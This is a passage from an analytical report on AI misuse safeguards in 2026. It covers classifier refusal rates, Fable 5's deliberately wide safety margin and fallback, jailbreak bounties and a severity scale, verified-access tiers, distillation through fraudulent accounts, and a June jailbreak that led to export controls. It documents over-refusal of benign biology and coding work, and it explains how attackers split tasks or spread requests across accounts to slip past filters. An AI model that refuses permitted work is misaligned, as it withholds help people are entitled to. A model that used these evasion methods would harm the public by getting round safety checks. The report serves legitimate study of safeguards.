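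The first generation also increased the computation needed by almost a quarter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced this by checking in two stages. A probe, a very simple classifier, reads the activations that the main model produces anyway as it writes. If they look suspicious, a larger classifier examines the request and the answer together. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, including a fast check for whether the subject is biology.

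| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts by testers | Traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One check on both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

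A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours. Anthropic ran that system for a month on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

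The cost saving is very large, but the other improvements are less certain. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop because it compares it with the 0.38 points from 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The evidence on jailbreaks is also thin. At the oldest system's rate, we would expect testers to find between three and four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and there is about a 12% chance that they would find one or none. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

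### Why a 1% error rate is high

If harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose a model gets a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 |

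Only about one flagged request in 102 is harmful, so blocking every flagged request breaks even when stopping one attack is worth losing about 101 honest answers. For the same reason, a provider can't treat a flag as evidence of guilt. If it closed the account behind every flagged request, it would punish the senders of about 10,000 honest requests to stop 99 harmful ones.

Suppose that, instead of refusing, the system falls back to a weaker model whose answer is worth 80% as much to an honest user but nothing to an attacker. An honest user flagged by mistake then loses a fifth of the answer's value, so the break-even point falls from 101 honest answers per attack to about 20. In practice the weaker model may also help the attacker a little, which reduces the benefit.

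A second check helps even more. Suppose a first check that uses little compute sends 99% of the harmful requests and 5.5% of the harmless ones to a better classifier with the original error rates. The system then blocks about 550 harmless requests instead of 9,999, and stops 98 attacks instead of 99. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the harmless requests sent to the second classifier are the ones that look most like attacks, so it will probably make more mistakes on them.

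### Fable 5 and its safety margin

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, also lists requests about building cutting-edge AI. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

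| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotaging a power grid, smuggling out stolen data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences), writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block it for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large share |
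| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

Some defenders also use techniques on the prohibited list, such as ways of evading antivirus software. Anthropic prohibits these techniques anyway because they help attackers much more than defenders.

The classifiers deliberately block some requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the safety margin and says it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin catches some attacks that resemble ordinary work. It also gives Anthropic room for error, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only the material in the margin, which isn't very dangerous.

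As the margin widens, each extra attack stopped means blocking more harmless requests. Suppose that widening it in the invented example raises the share of attacks caught from 99% to 99.9%, and the share of harmless requests flagged from 1% to 5%. The classifier then stops roughly one more attack and blocks about 40,000 more harmless requests. That would be absurd for stopping petty fraud but could be reasonable for stopping a biological weapon, which is essentially how Anthropic justifies a wider margin. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the launch settings were "deliberately more conservative" and would send some legitimate work to Opus 4.8.

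Anthropic reported at launch that fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session may contain dozens of requests and the newer classifiers cover more subjects. Some of those sessions presumably contained requests that Anthropic meant to block, so the figure isn't a false-positive rate either.

External testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total on testing before launch. One outside partner found that the model complied with none of the partner's single-turn harmful requests about cyberattacks, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

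If testers find nothing in 1,000 hours, attacks could still succeed as often as about once every 330 hours, by a common statistical rule of thumb. A large criminal group could easily spend that long trying. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

### The August biology update

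Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but by June it was no longer sure this was enough. One reason was a test in which the underlying model, without any specific training, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Scientists can use that skill to deliver gene therapies, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

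The block affected students and patients as well as virologists. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's list to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test or help a doctor with clinical work. It still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

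This is good evidence that a provider can quickly undo a restriction on responses. Anthropic removed most of the excess in about two months, and it says that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. But the 85% cut in fallbacks means little without the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier catches, because switching the classifier off would have cut fallbacks by 100%. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research.

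In cybersecurity, the classifier that Anthropic added after a reported bypass in June flagged harmless coding requests more often, but the September release relaxed some limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the model may look for flaws in source code for any user. It describes a wider safety margin but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, which is possible if the classifier has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5, a less capable model, sends fewer cybersecurity requests to a fallback than Fable 5 does.

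### What outside testers found

Outside testers got much higher refusal rates than Anthropic's overall figures, mainly because they asked harder scientific questions than most customers do.

| Who measured | Model | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | All user sessions | Fallback in under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Fable 5 | Tasks in its general index | Fallback in about 8% |
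| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 | Long professional tasks | About 35% refused |
| Vals AI | Fable 5 | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% refused |
| LatchBio | Fable 5.1 | 100 tasks on developing medicines | 7 answered |

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release. Most of the fallbacks it recorded were on science questions. Fable 5 still ranked first on the company's index, partly because Opus 4.8 can answer many of the questions that the classifiers redirected to it.

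Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 twice, once with the fallback answers and once counting every refusal as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%, which moved the model from second place to 94th. A model can therefore have a high average score over all subjects and still be nearly useless to one profession, unless that profession accepts the fallback answers.

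Fallback can also make a model hard to evaluate. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log but not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they were grading. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8.

The most detailed test of wrongful refusal came from LatchBio, a biology software company, which ran Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks 10,552 times in September. The model almost always refused work on pathogens, as Anthropic intended. But it also refused some human genome analyses that are much less obviously dangerous, such as studying how genetic variants affect a patient's response to drugs. It never refused tasks about zebrafish, mice and other model organisms.

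Refusals also depended on the software around the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time when LatchBio ran it with a tool called Pi, and 16.8% with Claude Code. The biology was equally dangerous in both cases, so something other than the danger must have caused at least some of the refusals. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started the analysis, so users lost work they had paid for.

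LatchBio's results are consistent with the 85% cut, which mostly helped people with everyday health and educational questions. They also show that "false positive" has two meanings. Anthropic's system card uses it for requests that the classifier wasn't intended to block. A biologist developing a medicine would call any block on that work a false positive, but by Anthropic's definition it isn't one if the company meant to block the whole subject. A company could therefore lower its false-positive rate just by widening what it intends to block.

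In OpenAI's published comparison of o3 and GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues measured how safe and helpful the answers were on prompts chosen for their connection to safety, so their figures don't give the share of all ChatGPT requests that OpenAI blocks.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

In a simple count of jailbreaks, a trick that unlocks one harmless answer counts as much as one that unlocks everything. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. At the end of June, it judged every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor. But there was no agreed standard for this, so governments and rival companies had to accept Anthropic's judgment or make their own assessment.

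With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
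- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or learn the method.

If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. For example, they can raise it if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

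Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, to illustrate the comparison with existing tools. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw just before it became public in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that does the same today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing.

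This is the right comparison for deciding how urgently to respond, since blocking an answer anyone can get from a free tool mostly hurts defenders. Its weakness, which all arguments from marginal risk share, is that the same output from a jailbroken model gets a lower score as open-weight models improve, even if attackers are doing more damage overall. A careless release by one company would also lower the scores of every other company's jailbreaks. The company that built the safeguard has an interest in a low score, so the scale will be more useful if outsiders do the scoring.

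### What a filter on single answers misses

A classifier works only where the provider runs it, and people who download a model's weights can also train away its refusals. Fable 5 therefore has a classifier for distillation, which could otherwise transfer some of its abilities to an open-weight model.

An attacker can also divide a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Sharma and colleagues used a simple model of a process with many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the attacker can try three times at each step, with the same chance each time, the chance per step rises to about 94%, and the chance of getting all ten answers rises to about 52%.

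A provider can catch some of these repeated attempts by looking at many requests together, but an attacker who spreads the work over several accounts or several companies' models would be much harder to spot. To detect such attempts, Anthropic keeps all requests to Fable 5 and its answers for 30 days, including those of business customers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its official evaluation under this policy because it would have had to hand over its secret questions. A hospital or law firm might have similar objections.

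The user's purpose is still the hardest thing for a filter to determine. Checking the answer instead of the request doesn't help, because a working exploit is equally useful to a security tester and a criminal, and both can claim to have permission. Anthropic concedes that high-risk security work differs from crime only in who does it and with what authorisation. It plans to keep blocking such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

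## Records of verified and limited access

Providers also restrict access, because a filter on single answers can't account for who is asking or why. They can verify who a user is before deciding what the model may do for them, or limit what the model does for everyone.

### The case for a head start

Most access programmes in cybersecurity rest on differential access, which means giving defenders better tools than attackers. A plain ban on dangerous functions tends to give attackers the advantage, because honest defenders obey it while attackers find a substitute.

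Supporters of differential access want it to tighten as models get more dangerous. Anyone could use the weaker tools, vetted people could use stronger ones, and only a few organisations could use the strongest. An organisation's priority would depend on how many people rely on its security and whether it can keep a dangerous tool from people who would misuse it. These criteria often conflict. A small water company matters a great deal to its town but may have no security staff, so criminals could easily steal its login. A trusted team could instead run the model and test the company's systems on its behalf.

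A head start helps defenders only if they repair flaws during it. Suppose attackers will have an equivalent model in four months, a set of programs contains 2,000 serious flaws, and their maintainers can repair 200 a month. They will fix 800, or 40%, in time. A model that finds all 2,000 on the first day doesn't change that number, though it helps the maintainers choose which flaws to fix first.

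### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

The largest attempt so far is Project Glasswing. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model.

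Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. There were far fewer flaws at the end of this process than at the start.

| Serious open-source flaws, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
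| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported without checking, because maintainers asked for them. It was early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but some had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough.

The number of flaws found then grew much faster than the number repaired. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Anthropic later said that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That total comes from a survey of only some partners, fewer than half of whom said how many flaws they had patched.

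VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and has been sceptical of Glasswing from early on. Between September and November, the ledger grew by 11,813 findings to 37,966, and by 15 fixes to 217. VulnCheck calls this a staggering failure, which is a bit harsh, because the total includes many candidates that nobody had checked. About 1,600 more were duplicates of flaws others had reported, some of which have presumably been fixed too.

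EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count at the end of November, 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects had 629 confirmed patches. That is about 12%, close to the 14% of reported flaws that maintainers had patched in May, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of flaw.

Companies fix flaws much faster in code they own. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 issues in its own systems. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So many organisations are probably short of staff time, and access to the best model matters less than the debate suggests.

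We also can't tell from Glasswing how much of the improvement came from Mythos. Anthropic chose the partners, most of them already took security seriously, and they probably put extra people on the work after joining. Nobody compared them with similar organisations that were left out. Mozilla's figures are better evidence than most because they cover the same browser a few weeks apart, but Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Anthropic could easily run a fairer test now that some of its access programmes have a queue. It could admit equally qualified applicants in random order, then compare the repairs made by those admitted early with the repairs made by those still waiting.

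### How much time defenders gained

Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing on 2 June, bringing the total to about 200 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other companies to have models as good as Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

Open-weight models may arrive sooner. AISI estimates that they lag four to seven months behind in hacking ability, which would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. On that schedule, the first partners had at least four months before then, and the second group had two to five, minus the time they needed to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A small firm admitted when the programme widened in October had a month at most. These figures are rough, because an unusually strong model may take longer than average to match, but they suggest that the order of admission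 mattered a lot.

Attackers have made little use of the flaws that Glasswing made public. VulnCheck found 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It may be right, but a successful head start for defenders would also produce a low number. Attackers also ignore most flaws. Todd cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, about the same rate as for flaws in general. At that rate we'd expect them to exploit about six of the 442, and they have had little time to exploit the newest ones.

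In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a wider effort to help defenders and wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Proving that you are a defender

Glasswing's members joined by invitation, but most security staff have to apply for access. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its existing scheme for these applicants. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, each with fewer blocks than the last. Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the details.

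| Tier | Who can join | Main work allowed | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating intrusions, studying malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that break into systems to test them | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but now longer because of demand |
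| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | The riskiest tests | Up to 25 | None |

An identity check makes it harder for someone Anthropic has banned to come back under a new name. Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their registration number. Proof of profession is meant to keep out criminals who pose as testers. A testing firm can show an accreditation or public credit for a flaw it found recently. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide a recent report or client reference.

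The contract allows members to use the model only on their own organisation's systems unless they get separate approval to serve customers, and Anthropic can remove anyone who serves customers without it. Anthropic also keeps records of what members do so it can look for misuse that nobody noticed at the time. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

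Stolen credentials are a danger even when every member is honest. Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who has it. Defense Access members must replace their keys every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most, and from 15 December 2026 the tier won't accept long-lived keys. Red Team members also need background checks and devices that their organisation controls.

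Some customers object to Anthropic keeping records of their requests. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's top models can use the programme without data retention. For others, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This system should preserve most of the benefit of logging, although investigators may have less evidence if the monitor misses misuse.

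Anthropic tested the tiers with 50 simulated multi-step attacks, and Todd reports the results. The ordinary public model's safeguards blocked every attack at the first prompt. Defense Access blocked 46 of the 50. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. Anthropic says it still blocks uses such as ransomware in that tier. But for most attacks, safety in the Red Team tier depends on admitting the right people and noticing quickly when one of them misuses their access.

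Someone's profession is only weak evidence of good intentions. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic's monitoring caught them, but verifying that they were scientists wouldn't have.

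Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted biologists access that Fable 5's classifiers deny to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers the company's strongest model for biology to vetted organisations on similar terms. The results will be harder to judge than Glasswing's, because a software flaw gets a catalogue number and sometimes a patch, while there's no public count of the experiments that biologists could run only because a filter was off.

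### OpenAI's broader programme

OpenAI started with individuals. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the February launch of a programme with identity checks, an invitation-only level for more permissive models, and $10 million in credits for defenders. By 14 April, a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI had announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

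People in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refuses fewer security requests. It can examine compiled software, the form in which most commercial programs are sold, without the source code. This would help a thief as well as a hospital checking a program it has bought, so OpenAI started with vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. OpenAI lists US Bank and the security company Zscaler among the participants. It also let US and British government testers evaluate the model.

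OpenAI says it isn't practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wants clear, objective criteria that software can apply. The principle is appealing, and such a scheme can admit people much faster than manual review of every case. But an identity check confirms who someone is and gives little evidence of what they plan to do. OpenAI still selects who can use its most permissive model.

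OpenAI reports that its scanning tool, Codex Security, had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws by April. This figure is hard to compare with Glasswing's results because the tool was more widely available and many of its users were repairing their own code.

Google did something similar on a smaller scale in April 2025, when it offered Sec-Gemini, an experimental security model, free to selected organisations and professionals for research.

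### Who waits longest

The complaint that private companies decide who counts as a defender applies to Glasswing. Anthropic chose the later members partly by size, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing by size protects the most people per admission, which is sensible when places are scarce, but the electricity grid of a country with five million people would rarely come first, however badly that country needs access. The June group came from a little over 15 countries, and Anthropic said it intended to extend its reach much further.

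Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's 200 members were at most about 0.1% of that number. Independent researchers couldn't apply for Mythos through the verification programme until October, six months after the first partners, and they still can't join the Red Team tier. To qualify for that tier, a researcher who writes exploits alone, as many do, would have to join or start a firm.

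Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Many governments will dislike that a power company in their country has to satisfy both Anthropic and US officials to get the most thorough tests.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that regulators or independent institutes, rather than developers, set the tiers, publish the evidence each requires and check whether developers have placed their systems in the right ones. This would make the criteria more consistent and easier to challenge. It would probably also be slower, since any public body would find it hard to make decisions in two days. A simpler first step would be for companies to publish how many applicants they turn away, by country and size, which would make an unfair process fairly easy to spot.

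Open-source maintainers complain instead that a better scanner can give them more work. When Anthropic launched a free scanning service for open-source projects in October, the maintainers of curl, a program that moves data across the internet, published 34 of its reports. According to VulnCheck, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Free tools are more useful when they come with money or labour. Anthropic has set up a fund with $35 million in credits for groups that help these projects, but the credits pay for AI use and can't directly pay a volunteer to review a patch.

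### Limiting what anyone can do

A provider can also leave out the functions that make a model easiest to abuse.

| Limit | Danger it reduces | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting fine-tuning, meaning further training on a customer's data | Someone trains the refusals away | Using data that looks harmless |
| Hiding the probabilities behind each word | Cheap copying of the model | Asking the same question many times |
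| Withholding internet access and the ability to run code | The model carries out an attack by itself | Connecting its answers to the user's own tools |
| Capping the number of requests | Mass scanning, repeated jailbreak attempts and copying | Opening many accounts |
| Returning only finished results, such as patches | The user steers the model towards an attack | Misusing the results |

Fine-tuning needs limits even on a hosted model. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers used a provider's paid fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's protections, and others in which training on harmless data weakened refusals. The host can at least detect such changes, close the account and delete the altered model.

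Two systems with the same knowledge can carry very different risks if they have different tools. On Toh and Jain's five-step scale of autonomy, a system at the bottom only answers prompts, one in the middle carries out plans while a person approves each stage, and one at the top can acquire resources and start other agents. Taking away a tool moves a model down this scale but leaves its knowledge intact. This gives only modest protection against a skilled user, who can write a short program that passes the model's answers to a computer and sends back the results.

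Anthropic's security scanner uses the last limit in the table, and a person has to approve each patch it suggests. However, its list of flaws, which helps the owner repair the code, could also help a thief break in. Anthropic says the scanner is for code that the customer owns, but ownership is hard to check for open-source software, which anyone can copy into their own account.

### Copying a model through its answers

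Distillation is the leak that access rules have the most trouble stopping, because the copier needs nothing except ordinary answers. The copier writes many prompts that cover a skill, such as debugging, and saves the stronger model's replies. They then train their own model, the student, to reproduce those replies one token at a time. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

Loss = − average over tokens of log(probability the student gives to the stronger model's token)

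The student model has no access to the original model's weights, and its own end up quite different. It can still learn the skill, because much of the cost of building a strong model goes into discovering how to solve hard problems, and each answer, such as a repaired program, contains a solution already worked out. The copy is usually incomplete, since the student learns little about subjects that nobody asked the original model about. The student also has to be a fairly good model to begin with.

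Hiding probabilities makes a model harder to copy. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, perhaps 70% for one, 20% for another and 10% for the rest. If the API reveals these figures, a copier gets all of them from one request. If it reveals only the chosen token, the copier needs about 400 requests to measure the 20% to within roughly two percentage points. Most copiers train on the text alone instead.

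In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on an industrial scale. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so these accounts allegedly broke an access rule regardless of what they were used for.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against people linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI lab. In a letter dated 10 June, it alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* adds that the letter went to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren before a hearing on AI. White House officials also heard the accusation,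 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Anthropic's figures help explain why caps on volume didn't stop this. The 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days come to 640,000 a day, but spread over 25,000 accounts, that's only about 26 a day each, and a programmer might easily send that many in a morning. A cap tight enough to catch these accounts would annoy a large share of honest customers. The provider instead has to notice that thousands of accounts behave alike, pay in similar ways or ask suspiciously complementary questions.

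Only Anthropic has the records needed to link the accounts to Alibaba, and it competes with Qwen and was asking Washington for help. The accusation may still be true, and a company would take a considerable risk by inventing such precise figures in a letter to senators. But account records are better evidence that a campaign took place than of who ordered it or how much the resulting model improved.

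Anthropic told the senators that distillation helps China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. At the time, only Glasswing partners had access to Mythos Preview, so the copied answers presumably came from weaker public models. If so, limited access protected Anthropic's strongest model from direct copying. Counts of software flaws don't measure this benefit of Glasswing. This protection would end as soon as the public could query an equally strong model.

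Stricter checks at the top tiers can do little to prevent copying from public models. Anthropic could require a passport and a selfie from every customer, which would make it much harder to open 25,000 false accounts. But this would also shut out people without the right documents and dissidents with good reason to stay anonymous.

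## One model restricted at several levels: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models away from foreigners, but the company doesn't check the passports of ordinary customers. Within three weeks the same underlying model went through limits on responses, limits on access and a complete shutdown.

| Date | What happened | What the restriction applied to |
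|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters, and Mythos 5 with fewer filters to a few Glasswing partners | Responses for Fable 5, access for Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department required a licence for use by any foreign national, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone | Access on paper, the whole model in practice |
| 26 June | The department let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Access, through a list of organisations |
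| 30 June | The department withdrew its order after Anthropic had added a classifier, and Fable 5 returned the next day | Responses |

These steps changed only the model's safeguards and the list of permitted users, and removed none of its capabilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards.

### The Amazon report

In the week of the launch, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of this when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he told that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

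The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By 10 pm Anthropic had taken both models offline.

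Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

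### The government's reasons

The government has published no technical account of the bypass, so most of the detail comes from Anthropic. Officials explained their actions mostly to reporters, often anonymously, and their explanations aren't very consistent.

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) blamed the jailbreak, but said the model also had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used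 Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the order.

These worries call for different remedies. A better filter would deal with a jailbreak but wouldn't protect unpatched government computers, and the remedy for a suspicious Mythos user is to close the account. The order ended after Anthropic improved a filter, so the jailbreak was probably the main concern, or at least the easiest to settle.

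David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the bypass and had put a consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", in a Politico interview quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source close to the company disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying Anthropic got no details in the first call and never refused to fix anything.

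Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the best on-record account in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Jassy had spoken to Bessent only a day before the letter, so any government test of this bypass must have been quick.

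In June, four House members, two from each party, asked for the evidence in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether the government had tested rival models against the same standard. They were right to ask, because Anthropic's defence depended on what those models could do.

### What the bypass could do

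Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the night of the order, described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model had found a few minor flaws that were already known. At the end of June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (a predecessor of the open-weight Kimi K3) could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Cybersecurity experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the problem Amazon had found.

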